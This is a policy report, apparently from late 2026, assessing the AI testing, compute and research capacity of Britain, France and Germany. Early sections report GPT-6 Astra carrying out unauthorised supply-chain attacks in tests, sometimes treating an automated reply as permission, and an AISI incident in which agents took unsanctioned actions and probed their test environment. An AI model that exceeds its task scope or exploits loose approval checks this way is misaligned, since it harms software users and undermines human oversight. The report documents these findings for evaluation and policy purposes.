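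Britain could act on the finding at once because AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on cyber defence. The NCSC had helped review the range's security design. When the results came out, it told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take old systems offline if they could not be monitored or repaired, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An allied government that receives AISI's results also gets practical advice on responding to them.

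### What GPT-6 Astra did without permission

The September tests of GPT-6 Astra measured whether the model would stay within its instructions. AISI gave it a security task in a simulated environment and counted how often it went outside the task's scope to carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, but for GPT-6 Astra the figure was 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

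AISI then reworded the task to limit it explicitly to a list of components inside the local environment. The model still occasionally carried out complete attacks. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The tests put no real system at risk, and they ran without the filters that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour. A model may also act differently if it notices that its surroundings are simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results. A customer therefore can't infer from the figures how often the public version would misbehave. But the newer model broke its limits more often than its predecessors under the same conditions, which a customer would struggle to discover alone.

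AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but published these findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began offering the model. OpenAI released the model despite the problem, which it disclosed in the system card, the safety document published at launch. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, discusses the outside evaluation described in that document. AISI can warn developers and ministers, but it has no power to delay a release.

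### Can the institute contain what it tests?

AISI has had a failure of its own. The nineteen unsanctioned actions mentioned earlier happened in July 2026, in ten of the 122 runs of an AISI cyber test, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters, as it often does to learn what a model can do. It contained the incident in about an hour and later identified Mythos 5 as the model that had pursued a supply-chain attack.

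The institute disclosed the incident, worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agent had left there, and began adding real-time monitoring to its tests. SecurityBrief UK reports that it also tightened internet access. The Zero Energy tests ran with the internet off. A partner should still ask for proof that these measures work. In April, an agent that AISI had confined to a test environment named the institute, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of its research history. A model under test might therefore pick up other sensitive information too.

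Secrets are not especially safe in the wider British government either. In late November a cyberattack shut down many of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, and he ordered a review of every department's defences. The attack is a reason to keep model weights off ordinary government networks, though it doesn't show that AISI's own systems are weak.

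### The international network

Britain also coordinates a network of government institutes that compare methods for testing AI. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By February 2026 it had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

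The members' joint tests are mainly meant to improve testing methods. In the July 2025 exercise, Singapore led tests of AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led tests for cybersecurity threats. The useful results were lessons about method, such as how much a score depends on how testers set up the task. The members did not use the exercise to rank models or declare any of them safe. They met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common practice. The work is slow, but it matters because a Japanese agency can rely on a British result only if both agree on how to test.

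The network gives its members no right to test unreleased models. Developers decide whether to grant access to each institute separately, so Britain has added bilateral agreements, including one with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. The American institute is still Britain's closest testing partner. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Later that year, they tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it less capable in cyber than the leading closed American models.

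The partnership with the United States has outlasted a change of government in both countries. It also gives Washington an independent assessment of Chinese progress. AISI found in a separate comparison that recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

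### What British law requires

No British law requires a developer to give AISI a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists this among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Developers also have no duty to report dangerous incidents or near misses, and no authority can stop an unsafe release. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator would be able to demand independent checks, pause high-risk training and ban a model's deployment.

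The committee would keep this regulator separate from AISI, which is probably the right choice for a testing partner. Companies show the institute their models' worst flaws partly because it can't punish them for what it finds. If the institute could also ban models, company lawyers would want to approve every file before sharing it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called the law "patchy and confused" in its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It was mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, but it too proposed a statutory body with power to test systems before they reach the market, as Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) note in *AI & Human Rights*.

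The government has been cautious. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Byrne in September only that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. In October he announced that the government would consider how to use legislation to make companies report serious AI incidents. Burnham's statement of 30 November promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and managed IT providers, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The bill would help Britain learn about attacks on hospitals, but it would not replace a rule requiring AI developers to report agents that escape from tests.

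A legal right to test models would make Britain less dependent on developers' goodwill, but it could not resolve a conflict with the US government. Suppose Parliament required access before release, and the US government then issued another order like the one in June, forbidding a developer to let foreigners use its model. The company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market, and most would stay out. Neither AISI nor British customers would then have access to the model.

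### Chips, electricity and Google DeepMind

Britain cannot match the United States or China in computing power or developers (McElroy, 2026, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*). Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, around a fifth of the number planned for the Japanese project described earlier. It is useful for university research and some of AISI's work, but far too small for a frontier training run.

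Building more data centres is expensive because British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world. Key, in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, suggests that energy costs leave Britain worse placed than some of its European neighbours to develop its own alternatives to American models. An AI data centre runs day and night for years, so even a modest difference in electricity prices can decide where a company builds it. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) presents the view that Britain and Canada should give up on ever larger models and concentrate on using AI well in industry, health care and defence. That makes economic sense, but it would leave Britain dependent on foreign models.

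Google DeepMind is the nearest thing Britain has to a frontier developer. It is based in London, employs many of the country's best AI researchers and helps build Google's Gemini models. But Google, its American owner since 2014, decides where to train the models, who may use them and how much to spend, so the British prime minister has no more control over Gemini than over Claude. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August 2026 and became the lab's chair, according to McElroy. Prime Minister Burnham still has access to him and phoned him in late November.

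An American order could also stop the laboratory's British researchers in London from working on a model they had helped to create. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Google could receive a similar one. Since January 2022, the National Security and Investment Act has let British ministers block the sale of a British AI firm on security grounds, but it cannot undo Google's purchase of the laboratory eight years earlier.

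DeepMind still helps Britain as a partner because it keeps skilled people in London, some of whom move to AISI. Anthropic has opened an office nearby in King's Cross. Key warns, though, that American companies would have less reason to hire in London if their staff there could lose access to the newest models at any moment.

### Norway, Washington and the choice between them

Norway has plentiful clean electricity, which Britain lacks. On 12 November the two countries signed a statement on AI that covers computing, defence, security testing and international rules. According to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, they will explore secure commercial hosting for national computing resources and public workloads, and using new AI chips from either country. The day before the signing, Britain announced an investment in Fractile, a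 British company that designs such chips. AISI will share testing methods with its counterpart, AI Norway.

If British public bodies could run their systems on Norwegian power, it would ease one of the UK's main constraints. But the statement creates no legal obligations, and all cooperation depends on "available resources". Because it also sets no site, budget or date, it counts as a plan on the second test.

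The United States and the United Kingdom signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025 to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, but Washington suspended it three months later in a trade dispute. In June 2026 Key described it as "still on ice". The two countries' testing institutes kept working together and published their Kimi K3 results in July 2026. Cooperation between specialists seems to survive disputes that stop larger agreements, perhaps because both sides benefit immediately.

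British ministers could respond by putting more effort into working with other middle powers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate, and that Britain should coordinate them while taking the lead on AI security. Burnham has adopted part of this idea. He wants members of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI in November 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. He has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Companies do attend when Britain invites them. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to a meeting with King Charles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

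Others think Britain would take a private deal with Washington if it could get one. Judith Dada, an investor and co-author of the report *Europe 2031*, told Key that even committed opponents of Brexit now privately welcome being outside the EU, because Britain can negotiate directly over chips and models. The report imagines the United States sorting its allies into tiers, with Britain at the top as a Five Eyes member and most of Europe below. British behaviour gives this view some support. Britain did not sign the call by Norway, Finland and other middle powers for controls on frontier models, or criticise Anthropic for leaving AISI out of the Mythos 5.1 tests.

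The June order is the best evidence against relying on such a deal, since Britain's membership of Five Eyes gained it nothing. *Europe 2031* concludes that only a coalition of middle powers, including Britain, could keep enough leverage to avoid being shut out. But a coalition can't supply the new unreleased American model that AISI needs every few months, so Burnham will probably pursue his compact without pressing any demand that would end the institute's access. President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails, is unlikely to make that easy. Other middle powers can expect Britain to share its testing methods and warnings generously, but not to risk its own access to American models for their sake.

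## France: its own model developer and a nuclear power supply

Mistral AI, which three French researchers founded in Paris in 2023, makes the strongest general-purpose models outside the United States and China. It has published the weights of its newest model, so a US government order could not cut off access to it. France also produces more electricity than it uses, nearly all of it low-carbon. But Mistral's newest model is well behind the best American models, and most of the data centres that would use the electricity have not been built yet.

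### Who owns Mistral and who pays it

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round, and the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it. The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* explains that the European Commission set up the roughly €5 billion fund so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. A year earlier the chip-machine maker ASML paid €1.3 billion for 11% of Mistral and became its main shareholder, according to École Polytechnique (2025). Mistral's investors also include Nvidia, several American venture funds and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, according to StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026).

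The French state therefore has money in Mistral but does not control it. French law lets ministers block a foreign purchase of a company that does sensitive AI research, a protection Britain lacked when Google bought DeepMind.

Mistral expects revenue of at least €1 billion by the end of 2026, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The company claims more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC. It also has a three-year contract with the French armed forces, which FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL mobilise 705 millions d’euros pour son data center* described in March as newly signed. The contract is some evidence that Mistral can keep secrets, because the French military guards nuclear secrets and chooses its suppliers carefully, but it is weak evidence of how well Mistral would protect a partner's model.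 Anyone can download Mistral's own flagship model, so thieves have little reason to try to steal its weights.

### Chips in use and chips on order

Mistral long depended mostly on American cloud companies for computing. It now runs Nvidia systems at a site in Les Ulis, south of Paris, and is building a larger one nearby at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* reports that the new site will have 13,800 Nvidia chips and 44 megawatts of capacity. That is about two and a half times as many chips as Britain's Isambard-AI has and half as many as the Japanese project plans.

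The opening date is less certain. Expansión's *Mistral AI, el competidor europeo de OpenAI, instalará un data center* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the site would open in the second quarter of 2026, while Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* gives the second half of the year. Until Mistral shows that the site is operating, a partner should treat it as under construction.

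| Project | Size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral at Les Ulis | Not public | In use |
| Mistral at Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW | Financed, with opening dates in 2026 |
| Mistral across Europe, including Sweden | 200 MW | Target for the end of 2027 |
| Mistral across Europe | Up to 1,000 MW | Target for 2030 |
| Campus in France with Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX | Up to 1,400 MW | Plan for before 2030 |

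Mistral is financing its largest target by selling computing capacity it has not yet built. Customers buy "European Compute Units", which they can exchange for several years of access once the chips are running. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that buyers commit for around five years and cannot leave early. The first five buyers are ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the financial institution Caisse des Dépôts. ASML also owns part of Mistral, and Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state, so their orders are poor evidence of what the open market would pay.

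Mistral borrowed 830 million dollars for 44 megawatts. If that were the full cost, a thousand megawatts would cost about 19 billion dollars at the same rate. That is more than twice the roughly 7.5 billion dollars Mistral has raised since it began, according to StorageNewsletter.

Microsoft will help pay for Mistral's expansion. In July it agreed to use some of Mistral's European chips in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The deal gives Mistral a steady income, but it also means that an American company will use some of the capacity that Mistral advertises as an alternative to American companies. The chips also come from an American company, Nvidia, so the US government could stop the expansion by refusing export licences.

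### How far behind is Mistral Large 4?

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 in October 2026 and announced the release of its weights later that month. The model has about a trillion weights and uses around 50 billion of them at a time.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. The preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. That was the best result for any model from outside the United States and China, but at least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

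On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced that version with one in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and Large 4 dropped from 38 to 25, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles from other outlets' reporting and no human checks them before publication, so the figures need some caution, although its account of the older version agrees with Tom's Hardware. If they are right, the gap between Large 4 and Opus 5.5 grew from 20 points to 33. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, so Mistral's position among them hardly changed. The most likely reason for these drops is that the developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models on material close to the public tests, though the new tests may simply be harder. Both of Large 4's scores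 are for the preview, and Mistral says it improved the model before releasing the weights.

Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said in June that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, a collection of reactions to the Fable 5 order. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, also quoted there, said that more investment would not let Europe compete with models such as Mythos, and that Europe should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

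Mistral replies that its critics are measuring the wrong thing, because customers who once asked who could build the most powerful model now ask how to use one without giving up control of their data and infrastructure. The June order strengthened this argument. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is pitching Large 4 to businesses afraid of losing access to closed AI.

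The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also claims that the model beats its Chinese rivals in some areas, including cybersecurity. It beats Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro on one of Artificial Analysis's three cyber tests, with about 82% against 79%, but trails it by 50 to 56 on the three tests combined. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 have far lower combined scores, 33 and 29, because they declined some of the tasks. A ministry probing its own network, or an attacker, may therefore get more help from a weaker model that does the work than from a stronger one that refuses.

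Geiping's criticism holds for general ability. Mistral's answer works only for customers who value a European supplier enough to accept a weaker model at a higher price. Large 4 costs $1.13 per index task at list price, compared with $0.13 for the Chinese model MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Defence ministries, banks and aircraft makers may well accept that trade-off. A company that only wants a model nobody can switch off could download MiMo-V2.6-Pro instead.

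### Nuclear electricity

Nuclear plants generate around two-thirds of France's electricity, and their steady output suits data centres. In 2024 the country exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, a record at the time. That surplus averaged about 10 gigawatts over the year, enough in principle to run ten one-gigawatt data centres.

France's electricity surplus shrinks on cold winter evenings, when homes turn on their electric heating. It disappeared in 2022, when corrosion and delayed maintenance closed many reactors at once and France became a net importer. A developer therefore can't rely on the average national surplus and needs a firm supply contract.

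Connecting a data center to the grid takes longer than building it. RTE, the grid operator, aims to connect a small number of very large sites in roughly three to four years through a fast-track procedure. Other large sites can wait longer, especially if they need new high-voltage lines. For a campus that applied in 2025, full power by 2029 would be a good outcome.

Data-centre projects had reserved 25 gigawatts of electrical capacity in France, compared with 0.9 gigawatts installed by the end of 2025, according to a 1 December post by President Emmanuel Macron reproduced in Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026). If all the reserved projects opened and ran at full power, they would use about 219 terawatt-hours a year, about two and a half times the 2024 surplus. Many will not open, since developers often reserve capacity at several sites and build at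 one.

The promised investment calls for the same caution. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. Fluidstack, a data-centre company, was to provide €10 billion of it. FrenchWeb reports that Fluidstack has since pulled out of the Bruyères-le-Châtel project to concentrate on the American market, and that a second project linked to Mistral, at Bosquel in northern France, has fallen through. The biggest remaining plan is the campus with Nvidia and MGX, which French media describe as the largest in Europe, according to Bug's *Mistral prikuplja 750 mln eura za podatkovni centar kod Pariza*.

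American developers short of electricity have an obvious interest in France, which worries Mistral. At a G7 lunch in June, Mensch warned leaders that the country could squander its advantage by letting American companies connect to the grid first. *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026) describes the debate that followed over whether to reserve French power for European firms. Formally reserving it would be awkward for a government that has spent two years courting foreign investors. Informally giving European projects the best connection dates would be much easier to introduce and harder for an American company to contest.

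### Public research, testing and defence

Inria, France's main public institute for computer science, has worked on AI for decades. Its researchers developed scikit-learn, a free machine learning library that programmers use worldwide. Inria can offer a partner expert staff and long experience of joint projects, but it cannot train a frontier model.

Inria also belongs to INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government announced in January 2025. INESIA coordinates Inria and three other existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the national metrology laboratory and a government office that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for business jointly steer the institute.

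This was a cheap and quick way to begin, and ANSSI brings staff who already handle secrets. But an American laboratory that sent INESIA an unreleased model would have to deal with several organisations that also have other work to do. INESIA has also published far less about testing such models than Britain's AI Security Institute. For now France is better placed to contribute to shared testing methods than to replace Britain as the first place to send a model.

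The defence ministry moved earlier and with more money. In 2024 it created AMIAD, an agency that develops AI for the armed forces, with a planned budget of about €300 million a year. A classified supercomputer outside Paris lets the agency train and run models on military data without a commercial cloud. Few middle powers have a facility where cleared staff could examine a sensitive model on government-controlled machines. But French defence planners value independence and would probably rather use the supercomputer for French models than to test American ones.

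France is also making security agreements with other middle powers. In June 2026 it announced a General Security of Information Agreement with Canada, which would let the two governments exchange classified material. The Canadian Prime Minister's office expects the agreement to open up procurement contracts and strengthen defence cooperation (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). In April, France and Japan had agreed to work more closely on security risks from AI models, on dual-use technology and on exchanges of researchers (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026).

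### Laboratories that need a permit

The EU's AI Act binds French developers, and France also restricts access to some research laboratories. A 2011 decree on protecting the nation's scientific and technical potential lets ministries designate a laboratory as a *zone à régime restrictif*, or restricted zone. They can do so if someone could use the laboratory's knowledge to damage the French economy, strengthen a foreign military, spread weapons of mass destruction or support terrorism. Anyone who enters without permission risks six months in prison.

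To hire a doctoral student from abroad, such a laboratory must send the ministry a file on the candidate and the planned research. Security officials check both, and the head of the institution may admit the student only if the ministry gives a favourable opinion. The check usually takes up to two months. French citizens undergo it too, but foreigners face more doubt about their past employers and funding, and some then need a visa. Short visits need only the institution's permission.

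Computer scientists protested when ministries began to designate their laboratories in the 2010s, complaining that officials refused candidates without giving reasons, that good applicants accepted other offers while they waited, and that the regime put off foreign colleagues. Supporters answer that the state cannot explain a refusal without revealing what it knows about the candidate, and that universities would otherwise offer easy access to sensitive work. Both sides have a point, but the delay probably does more harm in AI than in most fields, because companies hire quickly and France already loses many researchers to American laboratories.

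The regime also has advantages for a foreign partner. An American company would have to plan two months ahead to place an engineer in a restricted laboratory, but it would know that the state had checked everyone else who worked there. The French regime is also easier to enforce than the American deemed-export rule, because it controls who may work in the building rather than which technology may reach which nationality.

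### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the French presidency presented as the first declaration to collect companies' commitments to an international response to the risks of the most advanced models.

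ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers will publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut the models down. Governments will clarify who pays for large-scale damage, including across borders, and open confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories will work on a common testing framework, especially for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems. They will put non-sensitive results in a public repository and warn one another of serious incidents.

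The six states that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists four civil-society organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as BetaKit points out.

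Several governments took part without signing. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended, as did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* (2026). The list of participants included no official EU representative. Global News counts Japan among the states that endorsed the Call, but the other lists do not, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed afterwards that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

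The French presidency's statement contains no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He is right that nobody can enforce it, so a company that broke its promise would suffer only some damage to its reputation.

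The Call may still help testers, because an institute that asks Anthropic or OpenAI for access can now cite a public commitment to independent evaluation, which is more than most institutes had before. But the institute cannot insist on being the evaluator, because the developers did not promise access to any particular body.

### Independence from Washington and the 2027 election

France was not among the early signatories of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group. Its leaders have wanted strategic independence from Washington since the 1960s, and Macron extends this to AI. In November 2025 he described Europe's wish to design its own technology as "a refusal of being a vassal" and called for a European preference in public purchasing, according to Daily Sabah's *Macron urges Europe to cut reliance on US, Chinese tech giants* (2025). American companies can read this as a warning about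 future contracts. Smaller middle powers may find it reassuring, because France is less likely than Britain to drop a joint project to please the White House.

At a meeting hosted by Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, in Paris on 2 December, the heads of Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens backed eight joint projects. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) reports that Mistral and ASML will develop European computing capacity for advanced models, and that Airbus, ASML, BMW and Siemens will set up large chip design centres. InfoCom's *Κοινή διακήρυξη οκτώ ευρωπαϊκών εταιρειών για τη βιομηχανική AI* (2026) describes a plan for an industry-financed company that would pool orders from makers of cars, aircraft, weapons and robots and finish its first chip designs by 2028.

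The companies have the customers and engineers for this, which many European technology plans lacked. They have not yet said how much each will spend, and Macron acknowledged, according to UNN, that the projects had no fixed budgets or timelines. The French presidency estimated that they could add up to €150 billion a year to European output by 2030–2035 but did not explain the calculation. The declaration also does not name a factory to make the chips, according to Libnanews' *IA industrielle*, so the European-designed chips might still be made in Taiwan.

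French voters will choose a new president in April 2027, and Macron cannot run for a third consecutive term. The desire for independence should outlast his presidency, since rival parties also expressed it after the Fable 5 order, and most of the centre and right support nuclear power. INESIA and AMIAD are less certain to last, because both were created during Macron's second term and have not yet been through a change of president, whereas Britain's institute has already been through a change of government.

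A successor could most easily drop the plans that have no budget, including most of those announced on 2 December. Jordan Bardella's party, the National Rally, distrusts the European institutions that help finance Mistral and would probably prefer national projects to shared ones. The next president will also have to decide whether American companies may keep buying French power on the same terms as Mistral. A developer that wants electricity from France should sign its grid connection and supply contracts before then.

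## Germany: a strong research base with legal and practical limits

Germany's researchers and engineering companies could contribute more to frontier AI than its model developers could. Aleph Alpha, the best known of these, agreed in September 2026 to become part of the Canadian company Cohere. Many German universities have also committed to doing only peaceful research, which complicates some of the security work a partner might want most.

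### Research, machines and public money

Tübingen, south of Stuttgart, has one of Europe's strongest groups of AI researchers, who work at the university, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the ELLIS Institute. The ELLIS Institute is part of a network of European AI laboratories and opened in 2023 to keep leading scientists from moving to America. Munich has two large technical and scientific universities, and a group at one of them, LMU, did much of the research behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

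Germany's security researchers may be more useful to a partner. CISPA, a national research centre in Saarbrücken, regularly ranks at or near the top internationally for computer security papers, and Bochum has a Max Planck institute for security and privacy. Such groups don't need a frontier-scale training run to study how thieves might copy model weights or how attackers get round safeguards.

Germany also makes parts that the chip industry cannot easily replace. Zeiss supplies the mirrors and Trumpf the lasers for ASML's most advanced lithography machines. Siemens, Bosch and the carmakers hold decades of factory and vehicle data that would help train models for industry. But each company keeps its data to itself, so the government has no national collection to offer a partner.

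Researchers have access to JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich that opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, more than four times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI. Scientists from across Europe share it, so a single laboratory probably could not have it to itself for the months that a frontier training run takes.

Public spending on AI is harder to measure. *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, a November 2026 article on the news site Netzpolitik, reports that the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation tried to add up federal AI spending. Agora found about €800 million in AI-related items in the 2026 core budget, nearly three-quarters of it at the research ministry. Many of these items also pay for other things, and Agora could assign only about €125 million to AI with certainty. These figures exclude AI money in the government's special fund.

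The research ministry's draft budget for 2026 totalled €21.3 billion, according to the federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof, 2025), so ministers could move much more money to AI. In November 2026 the government warned that, despite Germany's strong position in research, the next eighteen months would decide whether the country kept up (t3n, *Das Zeitfenster schließt sich bald*, 2026). But the government's AI task force said that month that its targets did not entitle anyone to funding.

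### What became of Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, and German politicians long treated it as the country's answer to OpenAI. Before Cohere took it over, the company had stopped competing to build large language models and parted with Andrulis, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. It now focuses on specialised models for governments and regulated industries.

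In April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced that they planned to merge. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, committed €500 million in financing (Schwarz Digits, *Sovereign AI for the World*, 2026). The two companies signed a binding agreement on 16 September. The merged company will keep the Cohere name (Soltys, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, 2026). It will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, a research centre in Heidelberg and more than 1,000 employees (Cohere and Aleph Alpha, 2026). The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of the year if regulators approved it.

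Cohere is in effect buying Aleph Alpha, although the companies call the deal a combination. Cohere's shareholders will hold about 90% of the merged company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in hightechinvesting's *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*. Germany will keep jobs, a research centre and an important investor, but it will no longer have its own language-model company with a national profile. For a German ministry that fears another American order, a supplier based in Canada and Germany is still better than one based in California.

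Germany's other developers are more specialised. Black Forest Labs in Freiburg makes image models and publishes the weights of some of them, and DeepL in Cologne makes translation software. Neither offers a general model that could replace Claude or GPT.

German researchers want to change this, but they don't agree on how. In The Decoder's collection of reactions to the Fable 5 order, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU called for an "Airbus moment", with joint European investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen said Europe needed several developers because nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models, a warning that also applies to Mistral.

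### The civil clauses

A civil clause (*Zivilklausel*) is a university's commitment to do research only for non-military or peaceful purposes. About 70 of Germany's more than 400 universities and colleges have one, by the usual count. The wording varies a good deal. Tübingen's charter says that teaching, research and study "should serve peaceful purposes", so whether it permits defence research is open to argument. The University of Bremen went further in 1986 and rejected any involvement in research with a military use or aim.

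The state governments are responsible for universities, and their policies on civil clauses differ. Bremen has required its universities to adopt the clauses since 2015. North Rhine-Westphalia dropped a similar requirement in 2019 but let universities keep their own clauses. The federal coalition promised in 2025 to remove obstacles to dual-use research and to cooperation between civilian and military researchers, but it has little direct power over university charters.

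A civil clause has limited legal force against an individual professor. Article 5 of the German constitution declares research free and lists no general exceptions, so a university would struggle to forbid a lawful project just because the army was funding it. Defenders of the clauses reply that universities have a right to govern themselves and that the constitution also commits Germany to peace. In practice, the clauses restrict research mostly through committees, university contracts and the wish to avoid a public fight.

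In July 2024, Bavaria banned civil clauses, which restrict university research to civilian uses. The law also allows the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, and the forces of its NATO allies to use research results, according to the wording quoted by an opponent, the Bundesvereinigung Opfer der NS-Militärjustiz (2024). Under the law, universities should cooperate with the Bundeswehr, and must do so when the state's science ministry finds it necessary for national security.

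Some 200 plaintiffs, including the education union GEW, challenged the law and won on one point. On 3 March 2026 Bavaria's constitutional court struck down the obligation to cooperate, because only the federal parliament may legislate on defence. The ban on civil clauses survived because the plaintiffs had no standing to challenge it. According to the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), at most a holder of the right to academic self-government could have brought that complaint, and no university or faculty was among the plaintiffs. A Bavarian university could therefore still try to bring it. The court also remarked that the ban helps individual researchers, since it stops a university from blocking the military use of their results, and that it gives the army no right to take those results.

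*Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026), by the education union GEW, presents the ruling as an important partial victory. Bavaria's universities had been less hostile to the law's purpose than GEW had been. Their association, Universität Bayern, said in the consultation on the draft that they broadly shared the state government's view of the threat and accepted the need for a cooperative attitude to the Bundeswehr.

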